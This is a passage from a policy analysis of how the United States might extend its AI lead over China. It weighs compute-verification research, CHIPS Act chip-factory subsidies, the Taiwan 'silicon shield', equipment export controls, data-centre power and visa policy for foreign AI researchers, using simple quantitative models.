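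Verification research does not directly extend a national lead, and it hardly speeds up dangerous capabilities. It must be shared, since Chinese and American inspectors would each have to examine the other country's devices before trusting them. The main danger is misplaced confidence. If both countries slowed down because they trusted a device that one of them had learned to fool, the honest country could lose its lead without noticing. A government could also use tools designed for treaties to watch or control domestic researchers. For both reasons, outside experts should be free to attack the designs before anyone relies on them.

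### The precedent of Project Vela

IFP models its proposed DARPA programme on Project Vela, which the agency, then called ARPA, ran to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The project began in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. One part used seismometers to detect underground explosions, another looked from the ground for signs of high-altitude explosions, and a third put detectors on satellites. The first pair of satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a few days after the treaty took effect.

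The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The limits of monitoring from outside each other's territory therefore shaped the ban. An AI agreement might likewise cover only very large training runs if those were the only ones inspectors could recognise.

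Vela was also a low-regret investment. Its funding helped build a worldwide network of seismometers, whose records contributed to the theory of plate tectonics, and its satellites discovered gamma-ray bursts from distant space. Compute verification has fewer obvious side benefits. The best candidate is stronger protection for customers' data, which hospitals and banks would value when they rent AI chips.

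The comparison with Vela is weakest on the physics. Distant instruments can detect the shock waves and radiation from a nuclear explosion, but a training run shows little outward sign beyond heat and heavy electricity use, much like any other use of a data centre. Checking it requires some access to the building or the chips, and so the rival's consent. There may also be less time than Vela had, which was four years before the treaty. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, so a programme that started in 2027 might have a year or two to produce something usable.

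## Subsidies for chip factories

Chip factories cost far more than any of the measures discussed so far and take years to build. The case for subsidising them starts with American reliance on Taiwan. The 50- to 100-fold American advantage in producing computing power consists largely of chips that American firms design but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the US share of global chip fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022.

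### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise factories and $11 billion for research. It also introduced a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories and the machines they use, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, follows the spending. By July 2026, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects. The four largest awards went to these companies:

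| Company | Award, including loans | Example of a changed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | Second Arizona fab: from 2026 to 2028, then back to 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Ohio fab: from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | First New York fab: from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Texas fab: from 2024 to 2025, announced in 2023 |

The tax credit may cost more than the awards. It is worth up to $7 billion on a $20 billion factory. If all of the $265 billion that TSMC plans to invest in Arizona qualified, the credit would come to $93 billion, about three times the direct funding for all companies. The actual figure will be lower because the credit covers only fabs that begin construction before 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its site on 4 December.

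Companies that accept an award also accept limits on their business in China. For ten years they may not substantially expand advanced chip production there or in a few other countries. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule sets the threshold at 5% of a factory's capacity. The limits for older types of chip are looser. Recipients may not do joint research on sensitive technology with Chinese companies of concern or license it to them. A company that breaks these rules can lose its whole award. The limits matter most for TSMC, Samsung and the Korean memory maker SK hynix, which already have factories in China. These limits are the part of the programme that most directly slows China.

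### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, including $7.9 billion to Intel. The other recipients had received about $5.2 billion in total, because most must reach construction or production milestones before they get paid.

In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel, worth $8.9 billion at the time, in return for $5.7 billion of the company's factory award and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave defence programme. In the deal, the Commerce Department dropped every milestone Intel had not yet reached. GAO reports that officials now regard all six Intel projects as complete, including the Ohio fab that should open in 2030, because the company has spent the amount of its award on eligible costs.

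Taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise, and the government can buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. But the government has lost its main way to make Intel build particular factories by particular dates. It also regulates Intel's exports, and Intel sells heavily in China, so strict export controls could reduce the value of the government's own shares.

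### Whether the subsidies caused the building

TSMC's direct funding of about $6.6 billion was a tenth of the $65 billion it first planned to invest in Arizona and is 2.5% of its present plan. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei attributed the latest $100 billion in planned investment to strong demand from American customers and said the schedule would depend on the market. In its announcement, NIST (2026) credits a trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan reached in January 2026. President Trump prefers tariffs and has called on Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act.

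The subsidies probably did more to start projects than to enlarge them. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the law. GlobalFoundries, another recipient, reportedly waited for the Act before submitting construction plans. The AI boom would probably have paid for TSMC's later expansion anyway, though perhaps in Taiwan.

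### What the new factories make

TSMC's first Arizona fab has produced chips in volume since late 2024, four and a half years after the company announced it. It uses a 4-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean newer technology) and produces the same share of usable chips as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Apple expects its output from the site to pass 100 million chips by the end of 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of processors from there, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. The $100 billion increase in that headline comes from a misunderstanding at the December ceremony, after which Trump put the total investment at $365 billion. TSMC said the total remains $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

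Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process, so the first fab can make the silicon for the AI chips now in wide use. The generation after Blackwell needs a 3-nanometre process, which the second fab will use. In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) expected equipment to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027. Wei expects volume production at the second fab in the second half of 2027, according to SemiWiki. In Taiwan, TSMC is already selling 2-nanometre chips.

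A finished AI chip also needs packaging. Workers cut the silicon wafer into dies, test them, and join several dies to stacks of memory on a base that carries signals between them. TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) reports that in July TSMC was still preparing to build its first packaging plant in Arizona. The packaging company Amkor has delayed the start of its own Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. Wafers from Arizona are therefore flown to Taiwan for these steps, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). Most of the memory comes from South Korea.

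Federal research money was supposed to help with packaging. The department has cancelled $7.8 billion of awards from the $11 billion research budget, including the one that funded a national semiconductor centre, and has cancelled or paused its awards for advanced packaging. GAO estimates that the change of approach at the national centre alone lost at least two years of planning, and warns that the United States could depend on foreign suppliers for longer.

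Intel makes its most advanced chips in the United States with a process called 18A. TrendForce relays a report that up to 85% of these chips now work, up from 65%, and that Intel wants to move production of 80–90% of the main computing parts of its next desktop processor back from TSMC. Both this processor and the server chip that Intel has begun to make with 18A are general-purpose processors. AI data centres need such processors too, but not as a replacement for the specialised chips that train models.

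### What production in Arizona costs

TSMC's finance chief told CNBC that building a fab in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan. But Zuhair, in *TSMC’s Arizona Facility Production Is Just 10% More Expensive Than Taiwan Facilities*, reports that production costs only a tenth more. In *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), TechInsights criticizes commentators for ignoring how wafer costs work and applying figures that suit only a first fab with an inexperienced workforce.

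Both figures could be right, because most of the money is spent on machines that cost about the same everywhere. Suppose a Taiwanese fab consists of a $4 billion building that lasts 20 years and $16 billion of machines that last five. Replacing them costs an average of $0.2 billion a year for the building and $3.2 billion a year for the machines. If the building costs 4.5 times as much in Arizona, its yearly cost rises to $0.9 billion and the total rises by about 21%. If these costs make up half the cost of a wafer, the wafer becomes about 10% more expensive. Higher American wages would add to this.

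TSMC expects its foreign fabs to cut its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the early stages and by three to four later. It can afford this, since its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Customers also pay part of the extra cost, since TSMC charges more for chips made in Arizona than for the same chips made in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips at a higher price*.

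### Insurance against a blockade

A blockade of Taiwan would stop most of the supply of new AI chips to both American companies and China. IFP's estimates imply that China makes only about a tenth to a fifth of the computing power it obtains. The rest comes from American-designed chips, most of them made in Taiwan, that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

A rough model of the value of domestic factories assumes that the United States starts with ten times China's computing power and that both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year in normal times. A blockade then cuts off everything from Taiwan for two years. China keeps the 15% of its normal supply that it makes itself, and the United States keeps whatever share of its normal supply it can finish without Taiwan.

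| Share of normal US supply that survives | US advantage after one year | US advantage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 10% | 9.4-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 30% | 11.8-fold | 14.4-fold |

Even without any factories, the United States would be well ahead after two years. The difference between the top and bottom rows equals about four months of lead, assuming training methods keep improving tenfold a year. If the chance of such a blockade were 5%, the factories would add an expected 0.2 months. A longer blockade would make them more valuable.

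The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once the company completes its announced projects, so the bottom row describes the 2030s at the earliest. Today the United States is closer to the top row because it cannot package the wafers it makes. For now, packaging plants would therefore add more insurance per dollar than another wafer fab.

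This calculation leaves out most of what the subsidies protect. Cars, phones, hospital equipment and missiles also need chips, and a long interruption in supply would do enormous damage to the economy whatever happened in AI, so factories are a fairly low-regret investment. Their insurance value as a way to lengthen the AI lead is modest.

### The silicon shield

Critics of moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States worry that it could make a war more likely. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of Taiwan's "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name, and President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The argument is that China hesitates to attack because it needs Taiwanese chips, and that the United States has a strong reason to defend the island because it needs them too. On this view, if the United States could make its own chips,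 it would have less to lose from an attack and so less reason to defend Taiwan.

Some American politicians have reasoned this way. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, promised to defend Taiwan until the United States achieved independence in semiconductors, which he expected by 2028. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the opposite argument in 2025, saying that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan while it relied on the island for nearly all its advanced chips. He proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs at home, but Taiwan's government rejected the proposal.

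History suggests that chips are not the main reason for American support of Taiwan. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply the island with defensive arms, in 1979, eight years before TSMC existed. In 1996, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area after China fired missiles near Taiwan. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* puts TSMC's 1995 revenue at $1.1 billion, less than the company now takes in over three days. These cases don't prove that chips have no influence today, since the stakes and China's military strength have both grown.

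The half of the argument that concerns China has weakened. Export controls already stop Chinese companies from ordering their best AI chips from TSMC, so China would lose less from a war than before. Chinese leaders also treat Taiwan as a question of sovereignty, and they may accept heavy economic losses. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed strengthening this deterrent by having Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded.

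American dependence on Taiwanese chips can also invite an attack. In the blockade model, a China losing the AI race could reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 5.6-fold by cutting off Taiwan for two years. If 30% of the American chip supply survived, the same blockade would leave China further behind. American factories would therefore remove a reason for China to attack Taiwan, but also weaken a reason for the United States to defend it, and nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger.

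Current plans are too small to settle whether American subsidies would weaken Taiwan's silicon shield. TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and most of its newest capacity will stay there. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* that Taiwan's government says it respects companies' decisions to expand in the United States and supports more fabs at home. The silicon shield is a stronger argument against complete American self-sufficiency than against a partial reserve, and no current subsidy would achieve self-sufficiency.

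### Who gets the additional chips

Chips that TSMC makes in Arizona may not be used for American AI. TSMC sells to customers around the world, and smartphones account for 22% of its revenue. In peacetime, American companies can also buy its Taiwanese chips just as easily. A subsidy adds to the total supply of chips only if TSMC would otherwise have built less capacity. If the company would have built the same fab in Taiwan, the subsidy mainly changes where the chips are made.

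Suppose that subsidies do raise the world's output of AI chips by 10%. If the United States and China each get 10% more, their ratio stays at ten to one and the lead does not change. The most powerful models still arrive sooner, by

12 × ln(1.1) / ln 25 ≈ 0.36 months,

or about 11 days. If export controls keep all the additional chips out of China, the lead grows by the same 11 days, but dangerous capabilities also arrive 11 days earlier. In neither case does the world get more time to prepare.

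Sales to China therefore affect the lead more than the fab's location does. Supply is tight now, and IFP points out that every chip sold to China is one that American organisations cannot use. More factories would ease that shortage, but they could also weaken the argument for restricting sales, since a company with spare chips has more reason to lobby to sell abroad.

### Know-how and staff

A second production site gives spies and recruiters more people to approach. China's chip industry has benefited from experience that people gained at TSMC. Liang Mong-song, a former research director there, moved to Samsung and in 2017 became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Within about five years, SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips. SMIC had also agreed in 2009 to pay TSMC $200 million to settle claims over stolen trade secrets.

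These leaks happened without any American subsidy, however, and building in Arizona mostly moves knowledge from Taiwan to the United States. Besides the ban on sensitive joint research, Commerce works with the Justice Department to monitor award recipients for security threats, and some agreements encourage companies to share intelligence with the FBI. A recruit from TSMC is also less useful to a Chinese fab that cannot buy the machines TSMC uses. The risk seems real but smaller than the benefit of an experienced workforce in the United States.

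### Factories that open too late

Wei told investors that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years, and that there are "no shortcuts". The last milestone in the CHIPS awards falls in 2033. If AI companies fully automate AI research by 2028, as some of their leaders think possible, a fab that Congress funds in 2027 will open several years after the period when the lead matters most.

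Efficiency gains make the delay worse. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites research which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Over six years, that is nine halvings, or a 512-fold reduction. By the time a new fab opened, a rival could reproduce today's best model with a tiny fraction of the chips it needs now. The fab could still help with the best models of its own time.

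The objection applies less to money already spent. The second Arizona fab should produce chips in 2027, and a government could open a half-finished packaging plant sooner than a new fab. The objection is also weaker if AI develops more slowly than the companies expect, because a competition lasting into the late 2030s would leave time for several generations of factories.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

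The United States can also widen its advantage in production by limiting what China can make. Export controls on chipmaking machines date from 2019 and have grown stricter several times since. The most important machines print circuits on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and it has never delivered one to China. Chinese fabs use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a thin film of water. These fabs can produce fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

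These controls surely explain part of the American advantage in production, as IFP argues. But TSMC was ahead of Chinese chipmakers before the controls began, and IFP does not estimate how large the advantage would be without them. IFP sees the remaining equipment sales as the main gap in the controls, because China can still import DUV immersion machines for factories that the rules do not cover, and even its limited production of AI chips relies on American and allied equipment.

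The MATCH Act would close this gap. The version IFP describes would require the government to persuade allies to stop selling DUV immersion equipment anywhere in China, or else impose controls itself. The text in the December defence bill is reportedly softer. Allied agreement matters because the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

On the assumptions below, stricter equipment controls would extend the lead by a similar amount to subsidies, for much less public money. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. Raising that by a tenth would take about $6 billion a year, of which a 35% tax credit would cover some $2.2 billion. If this eventually produced 10% more AI chips and none of them reached China, the lead would grow by the 11 days calculated above. If stricter equipment controls halved China's own production, China would lose 5–10% of its total supply, and the lead would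 grow by 6–12 days. The entire increase that BIS requested for fiscal 2027, which would also pay for its other work, was about $260 million, or about an eighth of the cost of the tax credit.

The gain would be much larger if Congress also cut off China's other sources of chips. If China relied entirely on its own factories, halving their production would put it about 2.6 months further behind. Equipment controls and chip controls so make each other more valuable, whereas a subsidised fab adds little to either. Controls also slow the rival without speeding up the leader, so the months they add to the lead are better suited to caution.

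The controls do harm that doesn't appear in the federal budget. China accounted for more than a third of sales at several leading equipment makers in 2024, and lost revenue leaves these companies with less to spend on research. Controls also provoke retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics, to the United States one day after Washington tightened its rules. Controls also encourage China to develop its own machines, with support from a state chip fund that Egan puts at close to $100 billion. Subsidies do less of this harm because they take nothing away from China. China set up its fund in 2014, long before the CHIPS Act, so the Act can't have started the subsidy race.

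### Power and data centres

Chips extend a lead only when there is electricity to run them. IFP cites a projection that data centres could use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024, and that a single training run could then need 4–14 gigawatts. New transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build. Meanwhile, China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025.

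Much of what IFP proposes would need little public money. Congress could let new power plants and data centres connect to the grid sooner if they agreed to cut back when it was overloaded, and could stop a single state from blocking a transmission line that serves several states. Other proposals use federal credit. The Energy Department's $2.5 billion Transmission Facilitation Program has supported nearly 1,000 miles of transmission lines by promising to buy capacity on lines that might otherwise not get built. A new fund, paid for mainly by data centre developers, could raise $15–25 billion over five years and would protect other customers if a promised data centre never opened.

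Local opposition may limit data centre construction more than engineering does. Fourteen states are considering moratoriums on data centres, and New York has paused permits for the largest ones. IFP wants Congress to create zones in communities that volunteer. Developers there would get faster permits in return for enforceable local benefits, such as tax revenue or school funding, and would have to provide enough new power generation to meet their own needs.

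Relieving a power shortage can extend the lead more than a chip factory does, and sooner. Suppose a shortage would idle a fifth of the computing capacity that the United States planned to add in a year. Removing it would lengthen the lead by about half a month, and hardly any of the benefit would reach China. But it would also bring the most powerful models forward by the same half month. Someone who mainly fears that China will catch up therefore has a good reason to support this, but someone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare has none.

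Refusing to build might slow American companies by less than the full half month, because they can go abroad. Egan describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Computing power in the Gulf speeds up AI as much as computing power in Texas does, but American officials have less control over who uses it and how well its owners protect it. Public support for domestic power therefore helps keep data centers in a safer location.

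Lohn proposes making such support depend on adequate security, which would improve the deal. The government could also require developers to install the equipment needed to verify how they use their chips. Developers would have a reason to accept these conditions because a data centre can't earn money without a grid connection.

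## Training foreign students and engineers

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen came from China to the United States in 1935 to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. A year later officials accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and took away his security clearance. They kept him under watch until they deported him in 1955. Qian then led China's missile programme, which launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

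People who want to admit fewer Chinese students cite Qian because the United States trained the man who built China's missiles. Those who want to admit more point out that he had asked to become an American and went to China only because the United States expelled him. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official at the time, later called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Both sides have the facts right but disagree about whether the mistake was admitting Qian or expelling him. One case can't show how often graduates leave or how much they help a rival when they do.

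In AI, the worry is that a country pays to train people who then build a rival's models. This worry applies mainly to doctoral students, because research grants support many of them. Other students often pay for themselves. In the 2025–26 academic year, 54% of foreign graduate students and 82% of foreign undergraduates in the United States relied mainly on personal or family money, according to the Chinese news report *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (中国侨网, 2026).

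### How many graduates stay

Most Chinese scientists who earn American doctorates stay in the United States for years. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* reports that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates there stayed for at least five years. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) has newer figures, for broader fields, on the share of foreign graduates who still lived in the United States in February 2023.

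| Group | About five years after the doctorate | About ten years after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizens, all science and engineering | 83% | 85% |
| All foreign citizens, computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| All foreign citizens, engineering | 80% | 71% |
| All foreign citizens, all science and engineering | 73% | 68% |

The two columns describe different groups, who graduated in 2017–19 and 2012–14. Both groups made their choices before DeepSeek became famous and before the visa changes of 2025 and 2026. Newer Chinese graduates were less likely to plan to stay (79% in 2020–23, down from 83% in 2012–15) but more likely to already have a definite job or research post in the United States (60%, up from 49%).

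*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the best evidence on leading AI researchers. It starts from a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

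Sampling error alone, with only 100 people, means the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The sample also leaves out anyone who had gone home before 2019, so it measures how well the United States keeps established researchers, not how many of its students stay.

The ten who went to China were an unusually strong group. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. By some estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model cut the American lead to a few weeks or months in July 2026.

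Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about people who never come to the United States. Researchers from China made up 29% of the authors sampled from the 2019 conference and nearly half of those from 2022. Over the same three years, the share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

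In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of scientific publications, to look up the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five research papers. It had usable career records for 201 of them. Of these, more than half (111) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American experience, but 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

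The Hoover Institution, the Stanford University think tank that published the study, updated it in June 2026 to include two more papers. The number of authors rose to 356, including 271 with known careers. Of these, 145 had never left Chinese institutions and 80 had American ties. Among all the authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities train researchers and then fail to keep them. Their data can't support a claim about how many leave, because the sample consists of people who had worked on a Chinese company's models. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese students trained in the United States, 900 stayed and 100 went home. A researcher who studied only Chinese companies would find some of the 100 and would conclude that nearly everyone returned. The result would be the same if 900 had gone home.

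Some of the records may also belong to other people. The 2025 study places DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at Otsuka, a drug company. It lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied in China and is not known to have worked abroad. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and a database can easily merge their records. If that happened here, the true share of authors with American experience is probably lower than the reported 24%.

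That would strengthen the study's other finding, which matters more for policy. China can now staff a leading AI company mostly with people who never applied for an American visa. The core of the team is somewhat more international, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China.

### Students, working researchers and chip engineers

A foreign student who goes home takes mainly skills, because university research is usually published and a rival can read most of it without sending students. A researcher who has worked at a leading AI company also knows unpublished methods and which experiments failed, and could save a competitor months of work without stealing any files.

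Policies aimed at foreign students could also drive away researchers who already work in the United States. According to the Paulson Institute, a think tank cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If even a tenth of them left, these organisations would lose about 4% of their top AI researchers, and some would go to Chinese competitors.

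Chip engineers' skills are worth less without the machines they trained on. Since October 2022, US law has also required citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. The rule doesn't cover engineers who go home when their student visas run out, but those who have become permanent residents must either obey it or give up the right to live in the United States.

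### The break-even point

A training programme narrows the lead only if the people who leave add more to the rival's progress than those who stay add to the home country's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country trains 100 foreign students, of whom 80 stay and 20 leave to work for the rival. If each person who stays adds one unit to the home country's progress, each person who leaves would have to add more than four units to the rival's progress to narrow the lead.

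In general, for a stay rate s, the break-even ratio is

s / (1 − s).

The ratio rises quickly with the stay rate. It is 1 if half stay, 3 if 75% stay and 9 if 90% stay. It is 8.7 in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, which has 87 people in the United States and ten in China.

This calculation treats people who are refused as if they vanished. In fact many would study in China and work there. If a fraction q of those refused would work for the rival anyway, each adding one unit, the break-even ratio becomes

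(s + q) / (1 − s).

| Stay rate | If refused, none work for the rival | If refused, half do | If refused, all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 19 |

Foreign students may also take places from citizens, which has the opposite effect. If 30 of the 100 places would otherwise have gone to equally able citizens, the 6.5 in the table falls to 5.

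The number of doctorates China awards suggests that refusing a Chinese student often changes only where that student trains. In 2022, Chinese universities awarded 53,400 science and engineering doctorates, compared with 44,700 at American universities. From 2020 to 2023, about 5,800 Chinese citizens a year earned such doctorates in the United States. If 83% of them stay, the United States gains about 4,800 scientists a year, or 11% of all the science and engineering doctorates it awards. The other 1,000 or so would add at most 2% to China's supply. These figures cover all science and engineering fields, and those for AI could differ.

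Averages are a poor guide if a few people matter much more than the rest. Suppose nine of the ten researchers who went to China each helped it as much as the average stayer helped the United States. Yang would then have to contribute as much as 78 average stayers for the departures to help China as much as the 87 stayers helped the United States. That is conceivable, because Yang founded Moonshot, which built one of China's best models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also build strong models, so without Moonshot the best Chinese model might have been only slightly worse. The stayers include exceptional people too, and three of them founded companies in the United States. No study has measured how these contributions compare, so the evidence supports admitting such researchers but does not prove that every departure is an acceptable loss.

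### American visa policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has tried to make it harder for foreign students to stay in the United States during and after their studies. Courts have stopped several of the changes.

- **Length of stay.** In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule limiting students to four years unless they obtained an extension. Doctorates often take longer than that. A federal judge postponed the rule in September and struck it down on 16 November, so it never took effect, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026). Students can still stay for as long as their course lasts.
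- **Work after graduation.** Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets graduates work for a year, and those in many technical fields for two more. In October, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Ma and Hollingsworth (2026), in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work*, report that universities would have to pay. In mid-November this was still only a proposal.
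- **Skilled-worker visas.** In September 2025 President Trump raised the fee for sponsoring a worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled jobs, to $100,000. Two federal judges have blocked it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026). In August 2026 DHS proposed a replacement fee of $103,265 for visas that count towards the annual limit.

A leading AI company could afford any of these fees for a researcher it badly wanted. Start-ups would find it harder, and a university might stop supporting OPT for graduates who had no such employer ready to hire them. Even rules that never take effect can influence decisions, because a student choosing a five-year doctorate has to guess what the law will be when it ends. Ma and Hollingsworth add that in 2025 the government suddenly ended the legal status of thousands of foreign students.

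Foreign student enrolment has fallen unevenly. According to the Institute of International Education's *Open Doors* report (2026), the number of new foreign students fell by 18% in 2025–26. The number of Chinese students fell by 4% to about 254,000, and has now fallen six years in a row from a peak of 373,000. Among foreign students of all nationalities, the number of master's students fell by 22%, but the number of doctoral students, who matter most for AI research, rose by 3%.

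A survey of 809 institutions in autumn 2026 found that the number of new foreign students had fallen a further 15% (UPI, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*, 2026). The same survey found 15% fewer foreign graduate students and 6% fewer people on Optional Practical Training (OPT), 中国侨网 reported. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) cites a count of about 40,000 student visas for Chinese nationals, 34% fewer than in 2024.

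It is hard to say how much of this is due to policy. The universities in the survey blamed visas and travel restrictions, but also rising costs and stronger recruitment by other countries. About 95% of them thought students would probably look elsewhere if the government limited OPT, though this doesn't measure what students do. The figures above count only arrivals, and the newest official stay rates are for 2023, so nobody yet knows whether more AI researchers are leaving.

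Any effect of lower foreign enrollment on the national lead would take years to appear. A student who decides against an American doctorate in 2026 would have finished it in about 2031, well after some AI companies expect to have automated their research. Changes to OPT and work visas would affect the lead much sooner, because they apply to people who have already trained.

### Espionage and scholarships

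*If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion article, argues that American universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities" and calls for major cuts in visas for Chinese students. The figure in its title is more than twice the number of Chinese students in the United States, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since one well-placed spy can do a lot of damage. A 2017 Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so even students who don't want to spy could come under pressure, especially if they have family in China.

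The record of prosecutions is poor evidence of how common spying is. From 2018 the US government brought a series of cases against researchers with links to China, and many of them collapsed, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. This shows that investigators often accused the wrong people, but spying could still be common, because competent spies are hard to catch. Whatever the true rate, universities have less to steal than AI companies do, and a company can restrict what its employees see without the country restricting who may study there.

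The China Scholarship Council, a Chinese government body, generally requires the students it funds to return and work in China for two years, so their stay rate is likely to be far below 80%. If only 20% stayed, and half of the students would have worked for the rival even if refused, admitting them would narrow the lead if each leaver were worth more than about 0.9 stayers. A government worried about training its rival's workforce therefore has more reason to consider who funds a student than to consider the student's nationality.

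### How exclusion recruits for the rival

Researchers who feel unwelcome are easier to hire away. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. Chinese AI companies are now good enough that Chinese researchers can work on leading models without moving abroad or working in a second language. The Hoover Institution warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed up China's development of its own talent and reduce American influence.

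The effect reaches beyond Chinese citizens. Fanta Aw, head of the international education association NAFSA, said that students from several countries see more choices than they had ten years ago and that some are going to China instead.

Restrictions can also provoke retaliation, which Beijing hinted at when DHS published its four-year limit (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). The rule covered journalists as well as students, so it is unclear which part mattered more to Beijing. China could restrict American students and researchers in return, but so few of them work in Chinese AI that this would hardly affect the lead. Restrictions do more harm by making it easier for China to recruit its own scientists.

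### Four policies compared

Governments can admit students freely, screen them by field or institution, make it easier for graduates to stay, or train only citizens. The United States already screens some students. A proclamation that President Trump issued in 2020 and President Biden kept bars Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. Such rules can stop people from military research institutes, but they miss many others. Yang came from Tsinghua University to study language processing and would probably have passed the screening.

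The table compares the policies using the same kind of invented numbers. There are 100 foreign applicants. Each person who works in the home country adds one unit to it, and each trained graduate who leaves adds two units to the rival. Half of the applicants who are refused or deterred work for the rival, adding one unit each. Citizens fill three in ten of the places that become free. Screening turns away ten applicants. If it is accurate, six of them would have left after their training, and if it is no better than chance, two would have.

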